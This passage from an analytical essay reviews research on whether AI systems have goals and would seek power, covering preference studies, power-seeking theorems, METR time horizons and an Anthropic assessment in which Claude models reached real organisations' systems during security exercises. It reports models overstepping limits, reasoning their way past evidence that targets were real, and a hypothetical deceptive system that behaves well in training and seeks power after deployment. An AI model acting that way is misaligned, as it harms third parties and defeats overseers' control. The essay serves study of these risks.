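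The probes also don't show that the model used the information they found. Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to match a grid with the goal or the model in a different place. Changing a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not affect the model's choices. Only changing every layer at once, at other positions in the text, had an effect. Having a map that includes the goal square is also different from having a goal. The prompt mentions the square, so a model might represent its location without any tendency to go there.

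### Consistent preferences

The grid experiments tested a goal that researchers had assigned. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that models have without being given a task. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

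They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. Each outcome has an average utility and a variance, because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the property right 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

These functions fitted the answers of more capable models better. The largest models had circular preferences, like the tea drinker's, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. If coin tosses had decided the preferences, 25% would have been circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Their answers therefore had much of the consistency that coherence arguments predict for advanced AI.

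Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model might deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. But they also tended to give low ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion.

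One objection is that the researchers forced the models to choose, so a model could not answer that it had no preference or that the question made no sense. Suppose a model always answers "A" when it has no basis for choosing. When the order of the outcomes is swapped, it picks each one half the time, which the calculation treats as indifference. Swapping the order stops the habit from looking like a preference for one outcome, but it also makes a model that reacts only to the layout of the question look like one that has weighed both outcomes and found them equal.

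The answers may also depend on the wording of the question, which asked what the model itself would prefer. If asking what most people would prefer produced the same ranking, the simplest explanation would be that the model had learned from its training text how people rate such outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that different companies' models rank outcomes more similarly as they become more capable, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. That fits their view that models acquire values from the data, but it fits equally well with models learning only what other people value.

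The figures for human lives need particular caution because they come from fitted curves. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* × ln *N* + *b*, with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each country. If *a* is 0.5 for two countries and *b* is 1 higher for the first, the curves imply that one life in the first country is worth more than seven in the second. A moderate difference in how often the model picks one country can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate.

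Even a stable ranking doesn't imply that a model will try to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. A film critic can rank 500 films consistently without trying to make one. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the models would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is better evidence than the forced choices because it shows that the ranking predicts answers outside the original questionnaire. But naming a painting takes no effort and involves no obstacles, so it is still far from the persistent behaviour that the risk argument describes.

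### Consistent and random mistakes

Another approach is to study how models fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while the mistakes of a confused system should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence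 is 100%. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

They put each question at least 30 times to Claude Sonnet 4, to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and to models of several sizes from the Qwen3 family. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety, and the results were as follows:

- *Length of reasoning.* The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This was also true when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate.
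- *Size and difficulty.* As the Qwen3 models got larger, the random share fell on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.
- *Correction.* Allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced the random share in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it further, because the variance falls in proportion to the number of answers.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, this counts against the version of premise 3 that the classic argument needs.

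A critic can reply that the random share of a model's error may rise even as its answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 30 and a variance of 30, while a larger one has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 12. The random share rises from 50% to 75%, but the larger model's variance is less than half the smaller one's.

A system can also pursue a goal consistently and get inconsistent results. A burglar may get into only half the houses he tries, even though he wants to get into all of them. The measure counts a failed attempt at a wrong goal as part of the randomness.

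The choice of tests limits the conclusion further. Each test had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues do not think that training had given the models the wrong objective for these tasks. They divide bias into two parts, one from a model missing its training objective and the other from the objective differing from what people intended. Better models should make fewer errors of the first kind, but greater ability does not correct a mistaken objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second part would come to dominate when developers specify objectives badly, which is the situation premise 4 is about.

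Hägele and colleagues ran one experiment on goal-seeking itself, in which they trained small models to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether a system can correct its random errors. Hägele and colleagues point out that real-world actions often can't be undone, which makes averaging over many attempts impractical. They are right about a single irreversible step, but a system that drafts a plan can check it many times before acting.

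### Anecdotes and the search for ape language

Many of the best-known claims about goals in AI come from striking individual cases. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's famous "sentence" of sixteen signs was a series of requests for an orange.

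Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that researchers who study scheming often rely on anecdotes, don't use control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence doesn't support. For example, people often repeat that GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker to get him to solve a CAPTCHA. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

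Experiments in which a model avoids being shut down also lack controls. In some, the researchers tell the model to complete several problems but also to let itself be shut down before it has finished. Summerfield and colleagues propose a comparison with the same structure, in which the researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model wavers just as often about desserts, the shutdown result is evidence of how it handles conflicting instructions rather than of a desire to survive.

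They also compare models to actors. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown that he would hurt anyone offstage, and a model in an elaborate fictional scenario may likewise be playing the part that the scenario suggests. This is a strong objection to inferring a model's lasting goals from one scenario, but a model that plays a saboteur while connected to real computers can still do real damage. Anecdotes can't show how often that would happen in ordinary use.

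Summerfield and colleagues want better tests because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional company. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs.

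Seven runs selected for their bad outcomes are anecdotes too. Anthropic's researchers made them more informative by adding controls. They restarted the models from chosen points in the records, changed the evidence the models saw and observed whether the models still went ahead.

These experiments led Anthropic to correct its earlier account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Taking the models' words at face value had led Anthropic to a mistaken conclusion that was reassuring, whereas Summerfield and colleagues were mostly concerned about alarming ones.

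The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers added stronger signs of reality just before one important decision, the model mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

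Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence about permission made much more difference to it than evidence about reality:

| Change to the record | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 continued against the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
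| A direct instruction forbidding access | 0% |

This behaviour is what we would expect if the models were trying to complete the assigned exercise. They kept looking for the hidden data and did not start unrelated projects. One model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, although re-runs suggest that this was partly luck. Another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried eight times to abandon an exercise that had become impossible, which it would have had little reason to do if it were using the exercise as cover for a goal of its own.

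Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide what they had done, or worked together. It attributed their behaviour to recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The evidence favours reckless pursuit of an assigned task over pursuit of a private goal. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and failing to find a hidden goal is weaker evidence than a test designed to reveal one. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

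Even saying that Mythos 5 was "pursuing a task" may attribute too much to it. When a reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise was the last thing the model read, it stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it did so in only 40%. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues with whatever it has been doing. Giving the model the hidden data halfway through could help distinguish momentum from a goal. The model should stop if it was pursuing the data, but might continue if momentum was the cause.

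The classic argument applies even when a person gives the system its goal. The owner of the paperclip factory assigns the goal, and the harm comes from the means the system uses to pursue it. The incidents are therefore modest evidence for premise 5. Mythos 5 even looked for money to pay for something its plan required, which is the sort of behaviour the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The incidents are much weaker evidence for premise 6, since a clear enough instruction usually stopped the models.

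Such behaviour is much more common in some situations than in others. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. But in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

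Anthropic also built simulated exercises that the models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which it was, so these percentages are a poor guide to what the models would do in a real system.

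The differences between models are more useful because they suggest that training affects the behaviour. Mythos 5's training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, an omission Anthropic now considers a mistake. A version trained with a wider range of such exercises showed less biased reasoning. Premise 4 needs this kind of evidence about which training methods produce harmful aims or harmful ways of pursuing them.

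### Which sense of "goal" each study tests

Few of these studies directly test whether a system keeps working towards an outcome when something blocks its usual route, as premise 3 requires.

| Study | Sense of "goal" | Does the risk argument use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Using one's abilities fully on an assigned task | Partly. Premise 5 needs sustained effort, but towards a harmful goal or by harmful means. |
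| Arghal and colleagues | Moving towards an assigned place, with a map and plan to match | Partly. This is premise 3 on a very small scale, with no one trying to stop the system. |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Ranking outcomes consistently when asked | Only if the ranking also guides what the system does. |
| Hägele and colleagues | Making errors that consistently point the same way | Partly. Premise 4 concerns consistent errors, but mainly those that come from a wrong objective. |
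| Scheming studies reviewed by Summerfield and colleagues | Secretly pursuing an aim that developers did not intend | Yes, in versions where the system hides its goal until people can't stop it. |
| Anthropic | Pursuing an assigned task by harmful means | Yes, in premise 5. Premise 6 also requires the system to continue despite clear orders to stop. |

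## Reasoning from most possible goals to the goals AI will have

Tests on today's language models can't settle what a far more capable system would want. Some writers try to answer that question without examining any particular system. They argue from the whole range of possible goals:

1. Most of the goals that a very capable system could have would lead it to harm people.
2. The goal that an AI system ends up with is like a random draw from all these possible goals.
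3. So an AI system will probably have a harmful goal.

This is the counting argument, and it supports premises 4 and 5 of the classic argument together. Its defenders usually rest step 1 on the instrumental convergence thesis. Step 2 often goes unstated, but the philosopher Dmitri Gallow states it in *Instrumental Divergence* as the claim that if intelligence is compatible with almost any desire and nobody designs the system's desires, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, but calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

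### What "most" ranges over

There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most goals" has no definite meaning until somebody decides how to weight them. The standard example of a dangerous goal is "make as many paperclips as possible", but "make exactly one paperclip and stop" and "make exactly two paperclips and stop" are also goals. If a list had a thousand limited goals like these for every unlimited one, most of the goals on it would look fairly harmless. Listing a thousand variants of the unlimited goal instead, one for each shade of paperclip, would give the opposite result. Measures of optimisation power have the same problem because they depend on how we count outcomes.

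Agreement on how to weight possible goals would not be enough either, because equal weights express only an observer's ignorance. Developers' intentions, the training data and the training method all make some goals far more likely than others. Bales and colleagues point out that safety depends on whether seeking power would serve the goals that future systems have, which may not be typical of goals in general. They add that defenders of the argument should state any strong reasons to think those goals will be essentially arbitrary more clearly than they have so far.

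### Aeroplane windows, shields and evolution

Garfinkel illustrated the weakness of step 2 with aeroplanes. If an aeroplane has a hundred windows that can each be open or shut, there are 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible arrangements, and every window is shut in only one of them. Almost every possible design therefore has at least one window open in flight. People don't worry about this because manufacturers don't choose among the arrangements at random.

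The example shows that step 1 alone implies nothing about real systems. It doesn't show that AI developers can choose a goal as reliably as a manufacturer can shut a window. Nobody can check a trained network's goal as easily as an engineer can see whether a window is open.

Defenders reply that training often produces goals the developers did not choose. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and then destroyed the forest in new surroundings. In both cases, the rewarded behaviour was compatible with more than one goal, and the system did not generalise as its designers wished.

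These cases only partly answer the aeroplane objection. They show that developers can fail to give a system the goal they intended, but the goals these systems acquired were close to the intended ones. Collecting shields is a useful part of avoiding monsters, and no system in these experiments acquired a goal unconnected with its task, such as dancing the Macarena (one of Gallow's examples of a possible desire). Goals that differ slightly from the intended ones might still be dangerous, but counting all possible goals is the wrong way to estimate that danger, which depends on how harmful those slightly different goals are.

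Another reply draws on evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people use contraception and devote themselves to music or chess. So a process that selects strictly by one standard can produce agents who care about other things. This is a striking case, but only one. Evolution also had no designer who could notice that people were losing interest in having children and correct it.

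Carlsmith raises this difference in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while discussing some sceptics' objection that people seek power only because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems won't share this history. He replies that the case for worry doesn't depend on the human example, because power is useful for pursuing objectives whatever an agent's history. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, that evolution wasn't trying to prevent power-seeking and that someone who actively tries might not find it very hard to train systems not to seek power. He is still sympathetic to the view that planning systems with problematic objectives will seek power by default.

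The comparison with evolution also gives a reason to doubt that training will produce an agent with one overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories about instrumental convergence tend to assume such an agent, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. If training resembles evolution, AI may have mixed motives too. Mixed motives keep most people from robbing banks, but many people with mixed motives have still seized power by force.

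### A mathematical definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the best-known attempt to replace the informal count with a proof. They study an agent that moves among a finite number of states and always follows a policy that is optimal for its reward function. They define the power of a state as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

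- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now.
- V<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the greatest total of discounted rewards that the agent can collect from s onwards.
- E means the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is.

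The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the reward for the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total reward into a reward per step. Power is thus the success an agent could have from this state, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two doors. One leads to a state in which it is permanently off. The other leads to a hall with nine further doors, each of which opens onto a different room that the robot can never leave. The off state and each room have a reward that is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The off state has a power of 0.5, because the robot gets whatever reward that state has, and the average is 0.5. From the hall the robot can go to the best of nine rooms, and the highest of nine such numbers is 0.9 on average, so the hall has a power of 0.9.

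### The two main results

Both results compare the options an agent has in different states. Let F(s) be the set of futures open to the agent from state s, where a future records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) "contains a copy" of F(s′) if we can swap the labels of some states so that every future in F(s′) becomes one in F(s). The agent can then do everything from s that it can do from s′, except that some states have different names.

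- *More options tend to mean more power.* Whenever the futures open from s include a copy of those open from s′, POWER(s, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER(s′, γ).
- *Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. If the futures that follow a contain a copy of those that follow a′, then P(s, a, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(s, a′, γ). This requires that the agent can reach the places beyond these actions only by taking one of them.

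The word "most" has a technical meaning here. The permutations of a reward function are all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. The symbol ≥<sub>most</sub> means that, for every reward function, the left side is greater under at least as many permutations as the right side is. Turner and colleagues also apply this to probability distributions over reward functions. The majority doesn't have to be overwhelming, and a tie is enough unless one side has strictly more options.

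For instance, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to three end states in six permutations. "Off" gets the 3, and is therefore optimal, in two of the six. That fraction is the same even if the designer deliberately gave "off" the highest reward, because the designer's choice is counted as just one of the six permutations.

A version of the second result applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of lasting states, so they tend to avoid permanent shutdown. The robot has ten possible end states. If their rewards all differ, the off state is the best under 10% of permutations of those rewards. Under the other 90%, the robot does best to go through the hall. Turner and colleagues give Pac-Man as an example. If we keep the game's rules but vary its rewards, avoiding the ghosts tends to be optimal, because a live player can still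 reach thousands of other outcomes.

The results are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one route leads to three places where the agent could stay, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the second is optimal with a probability of two thirds, because seeking power would usually be a detour.

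Turner and colleagues also state the limits of their proof. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, while real agents seldom do either. The theorems also count all permutations of a reward function equally, but designers try to specify good rewards, so some permutations are more likely than others. Turner and colleagues conclude that they have not proved a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they conjecture that optimal agents that give heavy weight to future reward would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

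### Dreamland and two other challenges

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't establish what the risk argument needs, which is that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His most memorable challenge changes the example. Designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely from any state to any other, but every state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, the robot's choice looks like this:

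| | One shutdown state | 90 idle states instead |
|---|---|---|
| All end states | 10 | 99 |
| Power of the shutdown or idle option | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Power of the hall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Permutations under which shutdown or idling is optimal | 10% | 91% |

The last figure is 90 ÷ 99. The same reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive now implies that most reward functions favour counting sheep forever.

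A defender can reply in two ways. One is that the result is a reliable guide to behaviour, but then designers can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the system about it. The other is that a sensible agent would value all 90 idle states about equally and treat them as a single state. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, which also undermines the original conclusion about shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second reply.

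The second answer is surely right, and it makes Dreamland useless as a safety measure. Having 90 ways to do nothing doesn't help a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. A defender can add that the rooms beyond the hall, unlike the idle states, differ in ways that matter to many goals. But this is an argument about the goals of real systems, and it needs its own evidence.

Thorstad also objects to "premise shifting". The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which explains why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. An agent that wants to keep its options open might even prefer to leave people in charge of their own affairs, since it would have fewer agents to interact with in a world without them. The theorems therefore bear more directly on premise 6 than on premise 5. A defender could reply that a system expecting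 people to switch it off would have a motive to disempower them first. That would link the two premises, but only for a system that valued staying on highly enough to justify such a step.

Thorstad's remaining challenge is that permutations are "motivationally inert", meaning that they don't influence what an agent does. Suppose he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, and helping is best in only six. If he thought of 96 more crimes, helping would be best in 1% of permutations. He would be no more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and character rather than a random draw.

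This is a strong objection to treating permutations as equally likely. Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This argument has a gap, because the system might well learn that people consider shutdown the better choice but, according to the orthogonality thesis, could still not care. Whether training makes a system care is an empirical question, and the fact that the old lady is safe with Thorstad is little evidence about it.

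### Random desires without permutations

Gallow tests the counting argument by granting its most doubtful step. He calls a system's desires "sampled randomly" if they meet three conditions. First, we expect every possible world to satisfy the desires equally well. Second, each world is as likely to exceed this expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Third, we can't infer how much the system likes some worlds from how much it likes others. He then asks what an ideally rational agent with such desires would do.

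In a single decision between any two acts, even surviving and being destroyed, each is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more acts, there is a small bias towards those that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome can be wonderful or terrible by the agent's standards. The value of an act with several possible outcomes is an average over them, which usually falls in the middle, so such an act is less often the best. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of choosing the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. With three acts, none can have a probability below 25%.

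For agents that make a series of decisions, Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping their present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such. For example, stopping to gather resources would only delay a machine that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

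Gallow's results also depend on what he counts as an outcome. His possible worlds include the agent's own choice, so a machine that calculates pi may dislike stopping to seize power, and a machine may prefer being destroyed to surviving and doing nothing. This is realistic up to a point, but it also allows countless strange desires about the agent's own actions, like the utility function that rewards a broken robot for each twitch. These desires bring the odds closer to even. Bales and colleagues therefore object to Gallow's argument, as they do to the alarming ones, that real systems will not get their desires by random sampling.

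Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He assumes that an agent has a random utility function over final outcomes only. The agent's options are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation offers every option that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, on the idealised assumption that a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, almost every agent will choose them and accept some risk to get them.

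But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will tend to do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In situation B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

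| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent (one outcome worth 0, nine worth 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard-to-please agent (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The numbers are expected utilities. The easily pleased agent prefers the power to avoid the worst outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the power to promote the best one. We can't say which situation offers more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing what sort of goals the agents have, and the argument was meant to work without that knowledge.

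Tarsney notes, however, that the trade-offs mostly disappear if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless gaining it required a very large sacrifice or their prospects without it were already excellent. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power, we might learn little from convergence. How much we can predict from the counting argument therefore depends on premises 2 and 6, since only a system that far outmatched everyone else would have a good chance of near-absolute power.

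### Theorems about trained agents

Later work drops some of the original assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents need not be optimal to tend to seek power. It is enough for their decision-making process to be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many learning processes have this property, and the paper illustrates the result with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This answers the complaint that no real system is optimal. It doesn't show which settings developers will choose, and if they can easily redirect a process towards harmful outcomes, they may also be able to redirect it towards safe ones.

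Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to answering the aeroplane objection. They consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of these. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

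In the aeroplane analogy, inspectors have found 90 of the hundred windows shut and have not checked the other ten. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements of those ten has them all shut. Training has similarly removed most of the possibilities, but most of those that remain are still bad. However, 90 shut windows are evidence that someone has been shutting them, so the remaining arrangements are not equally likely. In the same way, a system's behaviour in training is evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, unless the new situation differs in a way that affects how the system behaves.

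*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* proposes a reason why a system might behave differently after deployment than in training. A system with harmful, far-reaching goals might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the harmful goals that motivated it. After deployment, the system would notice that the situation had changed and seek power more openly. If so, it would behave badly in the situations nobody checked precisely because nobody checked them. This argument is more serious than the one that counts possible goals. It describes a way for training to go wrong, which researchers can look for, and it would matter even if only a small minority of possible goals were harmful.

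### What the proofs leave open

None of these critics has found an error in the proofs. The dispute is now about whether "power", "most" and "shutdown" mean the same in the theorems as in the argument about catastrophe.

"Power" is the clearest case. Thorstad reports that Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of human disempowerment and argues that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The theorems' definition of power matches none of these senses. If a town's council handed every decision to a computer that ran the schools, buses and clinics unusually well, the residents would lose power in an ordinary political sense, but they might gain it in the theorems' sense because they would be better placed to achieve a wide range of goals.

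An agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza whose members are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney and Turner and colleagues all leave open exactly when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. How strongly an agent wants power also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state may seek power without destroying all its rival states, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

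Someone who cites the theorems as evidence of danger therefore has to show that training real systems makes harmful rewards likely, that the states in the model correspond to differences the system cares about, and that gaining the power it seeks would harm people. A sceptic who cites Gallow's near-even odds has to make a similar case, because those odds also come from a random draw that no developer makes. Even if the odds applied, they would offer little reassurance, because, as Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

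## Replacing the concepts with named capabilities, thresholds and scenarios

Critics and defenders of the theorems about power disputed whether "power" meant the same thing in the proofs as in the warnings. Writers can avoid such disputes by dropping the abstract word and naming what a system would have to do. Carlsmith partly did this when he replaced "superintelligence" with a list of tasks. Others have instead used a measured quantity, a threshold in a rule or contract, or a detailed story.

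### METR's time horizon

The best-known measured quantity is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. The headline figure uses a reliability of 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation:

1. Each model attempts every task in a large set about eight times.
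2. People attempt the same tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The hours measure the human work that a model can replace. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

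Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR's first results, in 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the old rate and tenfold at the new one. On the old trend, METR expected models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. A 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in less than ten months.

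People can use these figures without agreeing on what general intelligence is, and a forecast of next year's horizon can be tested. But estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

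The same multiple of time also adds more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The largest limit is that the tasks come mostly from software. METR's January post reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. The November update included some work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful,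 and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam converts scores on a different index into time horizons, which may account for some of the gap, but a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion error alone.

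A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to work that has to succeed nearly every time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. If so, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would manage 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Nobody has checked this directly, because it would require around 300 highly diverse tasks of each approximate length, by METR's estimate.

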